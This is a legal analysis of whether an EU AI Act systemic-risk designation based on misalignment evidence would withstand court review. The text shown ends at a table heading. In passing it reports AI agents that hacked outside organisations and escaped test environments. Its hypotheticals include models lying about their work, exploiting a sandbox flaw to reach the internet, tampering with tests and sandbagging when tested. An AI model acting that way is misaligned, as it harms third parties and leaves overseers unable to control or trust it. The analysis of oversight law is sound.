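# Would an EU systemic risk designation based on alignment evidence survive judicial review?

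## What is a systemic risk designation?

A systemic risk designation is a decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to place an AI model in the most heavily regulated class of models under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. A company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is called its "provider". All providers have some basic duties, mostly documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional ones. A provider that thinks the Commission wrongly designated its model can ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

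The Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of the legal text, includes the Article 3(65) definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale among the businesses that build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. On its face, the definition therefore excludes harm that a weak model might do, however serious.

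### How a model gets the status

Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to receive systemic risk status. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model has the status if it has high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, these are judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

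A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations used in training as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold, and training it on twice as much text would put it well over.

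Under Article 51(1)(b), a model has the status because the Commission has decided that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The "or" could matter a good deal, since it seems to leave room for a model of middling ability with an enormous number of users. For this decision the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, whose text both Prighter's *Annex XIII* and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduce:

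- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its adaptability to new tasks, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
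- (f) its reach in the internal market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

The Annex does not weight these criteria or set a minimum number that must be met. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an overall assessment", but a single criterion can still determine the outcome. In its guidance on AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), the Commission takes the view that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". Such guidance does not bind the courts. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges this about the Commission's guidelines, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

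Point (e) is the natural home for test results. A designation that rested on evaluations would almost certainly have to go through it.

### The decisions a provider could challenge

The procedure is in Article 52, and it produces four kinds of decision that a provider might want a court to look at.

| Decision | Provision | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a model that the provider did not notify | Article 52(1) | The Commission learns of a model presenting systemic risks about which it received no notification |
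| Rejecting a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk | Article 52(3) | The model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has not shown that its specific characteristics make it an exception |
| Designating on the Commission's own initiative or after a qualified alert | Article 52(4) | The Commission finds that the Annex XIII criteria justify it |
| Refusing to lift a designation | Article 52(5) | The provider has requested reassessment |

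A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or after learning that it will. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission's power to designate unnotified models is meant for cases where nobody knew that the model qualified, or where the provider knew and failed to report it.

A provider that does notify may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The burden is therefore on the provider, which might try to meet it with evidence that the model behaves well. For a designation under Article 52(4), the Commission has to make the case from the Annex XIII criteria.

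Reassessment is a limited remedy. A provider must wait six months after the designation before requesting it, and another six after any decision to maintain the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A provider that objects only to the quality of the original tests has no new reason to offer, so its remedy is in court. The Commission "may" reassess, so it can also decline to do so. The wording covers only designations under Article 52(4), so a provider that lost under Article 52(1) or 52(3) has no express right to request reassessment.

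### Why a decision matters most below the compute threshold

The Commission does not normally need to issue a decision for a model above 10^25 operations, and test results are hardly needed. The presumption applies automatically, the provider notifies the Commission, and the duties follow unless the provider shows that its exception applies.

No presumption applies below the compute threshold. Article 51(1)(a) could in principle still cover a smaller model whose benchmark results matched those of the leading models, but the Act sets no benchmark score that would settle the question, and a provider can reasonably take the view that its model falls short. If the Commission disagrees, it has to designate the model, give reasons, and defend them with whatever evidence it has. For a small model that is unusually good at acting alone on the internet, that evidence would have to come mostly from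 evaluations. The Commission describes the power as a way to capture additional models based on criteria such as capability evaluations, number of users, scalability or access to tools.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The article also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would relieve many providers of the automatic status. It would also make individual decisions more important, because the Commission would need one for any model between the old and new thresholds that it still considered dangerous.

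### What follows from the status

Article 55 adds four duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model already has. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the provider must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. According to DATUREX's copy of the text, it must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

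The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its strongest instrument is Article 93, under which it can order a provider to meet its obligations or reduce risks, and can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

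Fines under Article 101 go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers to a request for information or refuses access to its model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, not only to providers of models with systemic risk. Designation increases the number of duties a provider can breach. This matters in practice because, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission needs only a provisional finding of infringement to keep a model off the market while it investigates urgent cases of serious danger.

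### Who decides and who reviews

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, carries out the investigation, but the Commission itself makes the designation and would be the defendant in court. The Office's technical capacity is modest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

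The scientific panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in their personal capacity in June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a model. An alert can lead to a designation, but the panel cannot designate a model itself. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026 and was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control.

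A company would bring its challenge to the General Court, which hears companies' actions for annulment against the Commission. The losing side could then appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. Both courts are in Luxembourg, and together they make up an institution called the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### Capability and propensity

Evaluations of AI models produce evidence of capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it is made to try. To test it, evaluators might give a model hacking tools, instruct it to break into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as deceiving people, cheating or exceeding its instructions. To test that, evaluators might give the model an ordinary programming task and see whether it tampers with the tests that check its work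 without being prompted to.

A model may be highly capable and behave well, or be weak and cheat all the time. A single event can also be evidence about both capability and behaviour. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. A successful intrusion is good evidence that the agents were able to carry it out, but much poorer evidence of how often they would do it again.

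The Act's vocabulary is mostly about capability. Article 51 refers to high-impact capabilities, and *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes general-purpose models as regulated "according to their capabilities". Autonomy is the Annex XIII criterion closest to behaviour, and it is debatable whether a model's propensities are a lawful ground for designation.

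### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known designation of a model under the AI Act, so no court has reviewed one. The Commission also hasn't published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires it to publish and keep up to date, though the article sets no deadline. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online services (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates that decision to 31 August.

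The Digital Omnibus on AI, which reformed the AI Act, did not change the rules on systemic risk designation. It took effect on 27 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and, among many other changes, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems. Its list of amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, includes none to Articles 51 to 55, Article 93, Article 101 or Annex XIII.

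The Commission could change the compute threshold or the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, without new legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments would have three months to object. The Commission is not known to have adopted such an act. As preparatory work, the European Commission (2025) published six expert reports on how to categorise models, including one on compute thresholds.

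The AI Office is asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the recent incidents, and Euronews reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. The doubts have a basis in Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider whose unreleased model caused an incident could therefore argue that the Commission had nothing to designate.

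## Can misalignment be a legal ground for designation?

A provider that wanted a designation annulled would probably first challenge it on the wording of the Act. It would argue that the Commission may designate a model only for its capabilities or its impact. Misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as its developers and users intend, is neither, so a designation that rests on it has no basis in the Act. If that is right, the quality of the tests is irrelevant.

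### The definitions

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This works well for an ability such as finding flaws in software, because evaluators can give several models the same task and compare the scores. It works badly for a tendency such as cheating, because a model that cheats on half its tasks does not in any useful sense "match or exceed" one that cheats less.

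The standard also changes over time, so a model that matched the most advanced models in January may have fallen behind by December without changing itself. Article 3(64) also doesn't settle whether a model must match them in every field or only one, which matters a great deal for a small model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre otherwise. Recital 111 gives the provider of such a model some support. In the European Commission's copy, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of capabilities and risk.

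Article 3(65), the definition of systemic risk, leaves more room for alignment evidence. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, but the definition also refers to reasonably foreseeable harm, which depends partly on how a model behaves. The general definition of "risk" in the European Commission's *Article 3* supports this reading, since it combines the probability of harm with its severity. If two models are equally good at breaking into computers, but one does so only on instruction and the other occasionally does so unasked, the second is more likely to cause harm. A bad tendency can also spread along the value chain, because products that other companies build on the model may inherit it.

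However, the test in Article 51(1)(b) is whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), not whether it presents a systemic risk. Point (a) mentions only capabilities, so it is unclear what the impact should be equivalent to. Recital 111 refers to significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach", which suggests that impact means the number of users. The Commission could reply that under Article 3(65) impact can come from harm as well as from reach, and that the word should mean the same in both provisions. That argument is reasonable, but Annex XIII counts against it, since two of its criteria concern reach and none concerns harm done. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines reach as a separate criterion.

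### The seven criteria

| Annex XIII criterion | Could alignment evidence come in? |
|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | No |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Hardly. Poor data may explain bad behaviour, but a behavioural test does not measure data quality |
| (c) Training computation | No |
| (d) Types of input and output | No. The criterion includes thresholds for each type, but these concern capability |
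| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Yes, at least where the evidence bears on capability, autonomy or tools |
| (f) Reach among business users | Not directly, though wide reach makes a bad tendency more harmful |
| (g) Registered end users | Not directly, for the same reason |

The dispute is therefore mostly about point (e). In Mishcon de Reya's copy, it begins with "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities" and then lists what these include, such as the number of tasks the model can do without additional training and its level of autonomy. The provider would argue that the opening words govern the rest, so "autonomy" means the ability to work for a long time without help. On that view, a model that completes a week-long project exactly as instructed is highly autonomous, but one that ignores its instructions after two minutes and accomplishes nothing is not.

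The Commission would point to the last item on the list, the tools the model has access to. Access to tools depends on how somebody has set the model up and is not strictly a capability, so the opening words cannot be as restrictive as the provider claims. The provider could answer that tools matter because they extend what a model can do, and that an inclination to misuse them doesn't extend it.

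### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the Act works in two stages. The Commission identifies the powerful or widely used models, and their providers must then look for problems, including misalignment, under Article 55. Using misalignment as a ground for designation would merge these stages. Consumer law may well apply to a small customer-service model that constantly lies about refunds, but such a model lacks the capabilities of the leading models. Recital 111 supports this reading because it treats systemic risks as the result of "particularly high capabilities".

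On the narrow reading, a systemic risk must always come from the model's own high-impact capabilities, so the Commission could never designate a model of middling ability on the ground that millions of people use it. Yet Article 51(1)(b) contains the words "or an impact", and points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII count users. EU courts avoid interpretations that leave part of a provision without effect. A provider could answer by reading "specific to" in Article 3(65) as "characteristic of". The risk would then have to be typical of highly capable models, but a particular model could present it for another reason, such as wide use. The provider would then find it harder to explain why bad behaviour could not also be such a reason.

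### The broad reading

The Commission's strongest textual support is Recital 110, the closest the AI Act comes to mentioning misalignment by name. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among systemic risks, alongside weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Under the recital, systemic risk is also influenced by how reliable and autonomous a model is, what tools it can access and how easily its guardrails can be removed.

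The code of practice lists loss of control as a systemic risk that signatories must assess, and it treats a model's propensities, as well as its capabilities, as a source of risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duty to deal with systemic risks extends to "potential loss of control". Misalignment is therefore clearly relevant once a model is in the regulated class. The Commission would argue that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing when it decides which providers have to assess that risk as when those providers assess it.

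This argument has limits. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot create a rule that the articles lack. Recital 110 describes systemic risks, while Recital 111 covers how to identify the models that pose them. Even Recital 110 states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". The code carries even less weight because it is voluntary and mainly concerns what providers must do once their models have systemic risk status.

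The Commission's view that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" also gives it limited support for designating a model on the ground of misalignment, because an agent can be both very autonomous and perfectly obedient. In the same answer, the Commission refers to "the model's autonomous capabilities and its agentic use", which is closer to the provider's understanding of autonomy. It also describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", which a provider's lawyers would certainly quote.

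The Commission's position is stronger when a provider claims the exception for a model above the compute threshold. If the provider relies on evidence of good behaviour, the Commission must be able to rebut it with evidence of bad behaviour. This reasoning does not apply under Article 52(4), where the Commission itself has to show equivalent capabilities or impact. There, a court would probably not accept misalignment as an independent ground for designation, but it would probably admit behavioural evidence that helps to show what a model can do.

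### Is the list of criteria closed?

If point (e) did not cover alignment evidence, the Commission might argue that Annex XIII is incomplete and that it can add its own criterion. The wording makes this difficult. The Commission "shall take into account the following criteria", with no "in particular" or "such as" to introduce them. The drafters did use such words within individual criteria: "for example" in point (b), "such as" in points (c) and (d), and "including" in point (e). They therefore knew how to leave a list open, but did not do so for the list of criteria itself.

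Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates models on the basis of the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend by delegated act. Parliament and the national governments can object to such an act, but that right would have little purpose if the Commission could invent new criteria case by case.

On the other hand, requiring the European Commission to consider seven criteria does not prohibit it from considering an eighth. The Commission itself has introduced the criteria with "such as" when describing its power to designate. Recital 111 also uses "such as", but to introduce examples of criteria already in the Annex, so it gives little support for reading the list as non-exhaustive.

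EU courts decide whether a list is closed by looking at its wording, comparing the language versions if necessary, and at the context and purpose of the law, without presuming either answer. The Act's purpose helps the Commission somewhat, because the Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, though it also aims to support innovation. But the wording and the amendment power make a closed list more likely.

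Whether the list of criteria is open matters less than it seems. The criteria exist to determine whether a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, so an additional criterion unrelated to either would be irrelevant even if the list were open. The Commission can already consider evidence that bears on capability under point (e).

### Why the judges would decide this for themselves

EU courts give the Commission some discretion over complex technical assessments but none over the meaning of legislation. The judges would decide for themselves what "capabilities" means in Article 51, and would give the Commission's interpretation only as much weight as its reasons deserve. A provider could therefore accept every test result in the decision and still win on the meaning of that word. If the losing side appealed, the Court of Justice could examine the question afresh, because the interpretation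 of the Act is a point of law.

Losing on whether misalignment is a lawful ground for designation would hurt the Commission more than losing on the evidence. If the General Court found a test unreliable, the AI Office could run a better one and the Commission could decide again, but better tests would not overcome a ruling that misalignment is not a lawful ground. The Commission might not be able to fix the problem by delegated act either. Such an act can update the criteria in Annex XIII, but under the EU treaties it cannot change the essential elements of a law, and the requirement of equivalent capabilities or impact is in Article 51 itself.

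Legal questions and technical judgments will sometimes be hard to separate, as with deception. Misleading a careful examiner takes some skill, and whether a model has that skill is a technical matter on which the Commission would have some latitude. Whether Article 51 also covers the model's inclination to use the skill is a question of law. A decision that simply called deception "a dangerous capability" would fail to distinguish the two questions, and the provider would ask the court to do so.

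### Using behaviour to prove capability

The Commission would be safer making a finding about capability and using propensity results to support it. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the threshold, and evaluators give it an ordinary programming task 200 times. In three runs, without being told to, the model finds an unknown flaw in the test environment and uses it to reach the internet. If the Commission relied on this 1.5% rate as evidence of propensity, the parties could argue at length about whether it would be the same in normal use. The rate hardly matters for a finding of capability, because three well-documented successes show that the model can find and exploit such a flaw.

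The Commission would still have to compare the model with the most advanced models, because Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalence. It would need to show that those models do about as well or worse on the same kind of task. If any competent model could find the flaw, the three successes would be weak evidence of high-impact capabilities.

Now suppose instead that the model lies about its work in 60 of the 200 runs. That behaviour is much worse, but it is weaker evidence for a designation, because even models with quite limited capabilities can lie, and a high rate of lying does not make a model any closer in capability to the most capable models.

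Propensity results can also help to explain a low capability score. If evaluators find that a model deliberately does badly when it recognises a test, it may be more capable than its score shows. The Commission could use this finding to answer a provider that relied on the score. To conclude that the model is as capable as the leading models, it would also need other results, such as those from tests designed to bring out the model's full ability.

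EU courts generally do not annul a decision because of one bad ground if the remaining grounds are enough to support it. So a decision that first found equivalent capability, and then separately discussed misalignment as something that made the risk more serious, could survive a ruling that misalignment was irrelevant. If the Commission instead combined everything into a single score, the judges could not tell whether it would have reached the same result without the unlawful part.

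### Models that have not reached the market

Some of the most striking alignment evidence comes from models in testing, including OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. A provider could accept the broad reading and still argue that the Act does not cover a model in testing.

The Act's text largely supports the provider's position. Article 3(63) excludes models still in research or development, and *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies Article 2(8) as a second exclusion. Under Article 3(9) and (10), a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A model that breaks into a company's servers has not been supplied to that company. "Putting into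 service" can include a company's own use, but Article 3(11) applies that term only to AI systems, which are models combined with other components such as a user interface.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Article 2(8) does make an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act covers. This probably does not help the Commission, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that description.

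An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, which Bot Mutiny also quotes. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This is a weak reading of the Act, even if it is appealing as policy. An effect on the market is part of the definition of systemic risk and does not meet the separate condition that a model be placed on the market.

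The Commission has a better argument based on the lifecycle of a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has a section on this concept. Soares reports that the Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Recital 110 also states that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The notification rule fits this view, since the duty to notify can arise before training ends. But the rule makes most sense for models that will be released to customers, so it supports the argument less for a research model that the provider never intends to release.

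Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public, and notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the company's incident. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to bring internal use within Article 2(1) and tests them against possible objections, particularly the exception for scientific research and development. Both sides can draw on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a product that it sells, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect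 people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a company's customer service might well fall outside that exception. The provider has the better argument when a model has only ever been in a test environment.

Experts have not settled the matter. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions", since the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. A case may come fairly soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.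 The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information. A finding that a provider neglected its duties would not establish that the Commission can designate an unreleased model, but a court reviewing it might have to decide how far the research exclusion goes.

The exclusion covers models and activities only before market placement. Nothing in Article 3(63) prevents the Commission from relying on old test records once the provider releases the model. The dispute would then be whether the released model is still the one that misbehaved, since providers often train a model further and add safeguards before release. The Commission may already be getting some of the relevant records. Its first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports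 that they include questions about whether models run in environments from which they cannot break out.

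## How is a designation challenged, and who must prove what?

A provider challenges a designation through an action for annulment, a lawsuit under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court decides only whether the Commission acted lawfully, given the facts and the law on the day the Commission made its decision. It cannot rewrite that decision or rule that a model is safe.

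The nearest precedents come from two laws on online platforms. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission makes the designations under both laws, and several companies have challenged theirs in court.

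### Who may sue, and by when

Article 263 lets a company sue over a decision addressed to it, so the provider itself could challenge its designation. It doesn't have to be European. Apple and Meta, both American, challenged their gatekeeper designations in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

A provider must sue within two months of receiving the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. A provider that received its designation on 10 January would have until 20 March. It must wait six months before requesting reassessment, so a provider that hopes to settle the matter with the Commission first will lose its right to sue over the original decision. It could not reopen the question later, for instance when defending itself against a fine, because an individual decision becomes final if nobody challenges it in time.

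Anyone other than the addressee must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Individual concern is harder to show. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, the Court of Justice has required applicants to show that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, just as an addressee is set apart.

A designation imposes duties only on the model's provider. If the provider then raises its prices or removes a feature, that is its own commercial choice, so the designation probably does not directly affect a company that has built a medical chatbot on the model. The company would also struggle to show individual concern, because anyone could have built a product on the same model.

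Civil society groups face a harder version of this problem because they share their interest in safe AI with the whole public. In the *Carvalho* case of 2021, the Court of Justice refused to hear a challenge from families who argued that EU climate rules were too weak, even though climate change affected each of them differently. Environmental groups can use a separate procedure to ask EU institutions to review their own decisions, but it covers only environmental law. A group that wanted the Commission to designate a model might also have no decision to challenge. It could bring an action for failure to act, but this requires a duty to act, and under Article 52(4) the Commission "may" designate a model but does not have to.

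A competitor did obtain standing in September 2026. The Commission had decided not to designate Microsoft as a gatekeeper for its Edge browser, and Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), the decision concerned Opera directly and individually, although Opera lost on the substance. PPC Land (2026) reports that Opera had standing because a designation would have forced Microsoft to show Edge users a list of alternative browsers, probably including Opera, and because Opera had answered the Commission's questions during the investigation, though in little detail.

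A rival AI company would find it hard to do the same, because the duties in Article 55 concern testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security, and none of them sends customers to a competitor.

Joining somebody else's case is much easier. An intervener needs an interest in the result and may support one side, but it cannot make claims of its own. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 supported the Commission against Technius, the operator of the adult site Stripchat (ARTICLE 19, *EU Court of Justice*). The consumer organisation BEUC (2025) did the same against Amazon, while a German e-commerce association took Amazon's side. An AI safety organisation could probably intervene in a designation case, and so could a trade association of companies that build on the model.

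### Why a qualified alert is probably not open to challenge

A provider that sued as soon as the scientific panel sent a qualified alert about its model would probably fail, even if news of the alert had leaked. An action for annulment can be brought only against acts with binding legal effects, and the Court of Justice has held since *IBM v Commission* in 1981 that steps preparing a final decision do not have them. An alert does not change the provider's legal position, because the Commission may then designate the model, investigate further or do nothing.

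Apple's recent litigation supports the same conclusion. In *Apple v Commission*, decided in July 2026, the General Court of the European Union (2026) ruled on three actions, two of which concerned the messaging service iMessage. One challenged the decision to open a market investigation into iMessage. The other challenged the decision that closed the investigation, because it still classed iMessage as a regulated type of service even though the Commission had not designated Apple for it. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the court held both iMessage actions inadmissible. An alert is harder to challenge than either of those decisions, since it comes from advisers and precedes any Commission decision.

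The provider could still raise the alert's flaws in its action against the designation if the Commission had relied on the flawed part.

### The grounds

Article 263 recognises four grounds for annulment:

- lack of competence, for instance if the AI Office adopted the designation instead of the Commission;
- breach of an essential procedural requirement, such as the duty to give reasons;
- breach of the treaties or of any rule of law that applies them;
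- misuse of powers, meaning that the Commission used the power for some purpose other than the one the Act gives it.

Most of a provider's case would fall under the third ground, which covers both misreading the word "capabilities" and manifest errors of assessment. Most challenges to the test results would have to allege a manifest error. Claims of misuse of powers rarely succeed, because the applicant has to prove a hidden purpose.

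A provider could also argue that the designation is unlawful because the rule behind it is unlawful, which is called a plea of illegality. Apple made this argument against the DMA's interoperability duty, which requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products work with its own. The General Court refused to consider it because the duty was neither the legal basis of the designation nor part of its reasoning. The duty followed from the DMA itself once the designation existed. By the same logic, an AI provider could attack Article 51 or Annex XIII when challenging its designation, but would have to wait for a later dispute over the duties in Article 55 to complain about their burdens.

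The Commission has fared worse on the duty to give reasons than on any of the points above. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls *Meta Platforms v Commission* the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation. The challenge succeeded partly because the Commission had breached that duty.

The Commission had designated Meta for, among other services, Facebook Marketplace, where people list things for sale. Marketplace qualified only if businesses used it to reach consumers. Meta had no official record of which users were businesses, so the Commission used a proxy that Meta had once used internally, "power sellers", meaning users who posted at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80% of them in one category. On 31 July 2023, Meta limited users to 20 listings per category per month, or five for vehicles and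 property, and told the Commission that no power sellers remained. The Commission still designated Marketplace five weeks later, describing the limits as something Meta was still introducing.

The General Court of the European Union (2026) annulled that part of the decision. The Commission had wrongly believed it needed to look only at the previous three financial years, and it had not explained why Marketplace still had business users by the Commission's own measure. In court the Commission argued that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category, but this argument failed because it was not in the decision.

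The lesson also applies to AI models, which change more often than marketplaces do. Suppose evaluators test a model in March, the provider retrains it in June so that it scores far lower on the same tests, and the Commission designates it in September based on the March results. The Commission might still be right, for instance because users can easily undo the change, but it would have to explain why in the decision itself.

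Even so, the General Court restated in Meta's case that judges do not annul a decision for an error that could not have had a decisive effect on the outcome.

### Interim relief

An action for annulment does not suspend the designation, so the provider must comply while the case is pending. The provider can ask the president of the General Court to suspend the designation. To succeed, it must show that its case is at least arguable and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president also weighs the provider's interest against the public interest in applying the designation immediately.

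The Verge Today's *Tiktok interim measure rejected eu general court* reports that Bytedance, which owns TikTok, failed to show urgency when it asked for more time to comply with its gatekeeper duties. But in September 2023, the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's DSA duty to publish a searchable database of advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the DSA without years of delay.

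An AI provider would have trouble meeting either condition. Model evaluations, incident reports and better security mostly cost money, and EU judges treat financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The provider might do better by showing that compliance would expose trade secrets, but the Act requires the authorities to keep such information confidential. If the decision described a model that had broken into other companies' computers, a judge would need a very good reason to suspend the safety duties. A judge would be more likely to suspend an order withdrawing the model from the market, since a provider may never win back the customers it loses.

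### How long a case takes, and what annulment does

Bytedance got its judgment ten months after the Commission's decision, while Meta and Apple waited almost three years. The losing side then has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can argue that the General Court misread the Act, applied the wrong standard of proof or distorted the evidence by giving a document a meaning it plainly does not have. It cannot ask the Court of Justice to reassess whether the tests were convincing.

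A case can continue even if the provider retires the model or the Commission lifts the designation before judgment. The Commission repealed the Marketplace designation in April 2025, more than a year before the judgment, but the General Court held that Meta still had an interest in the outcome because repeal only applies to the future. Annulment applies retroactively, as if the designation had never existed. Technius also continued its case after the Commission revoked Stripchat's designation. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports the company's argument that new user figures showed Stripchat should never have been designated. The headnote of the October 2026 judgment in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the company's continuing interest in bringing the action.

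For an AI provider, retroactive annulment would remove the basis for any fine that depended on the designation. It might also support a claim for damages, though only if the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious.

After an annulment, the Commission can adopt a new decision as long as it corrects whatever the court found unlawful. The court can also annul only part of a decision, as it did for Marketplace. Or it can keep the effects of an annulled decision in force for a time, which the Commission would surely request if it believed a model was dangerous.

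### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof depends on which of the four decisions the provider is challenging.

| Decision | Who had to make the case to begin with | What they had to show |
|---|---|---|
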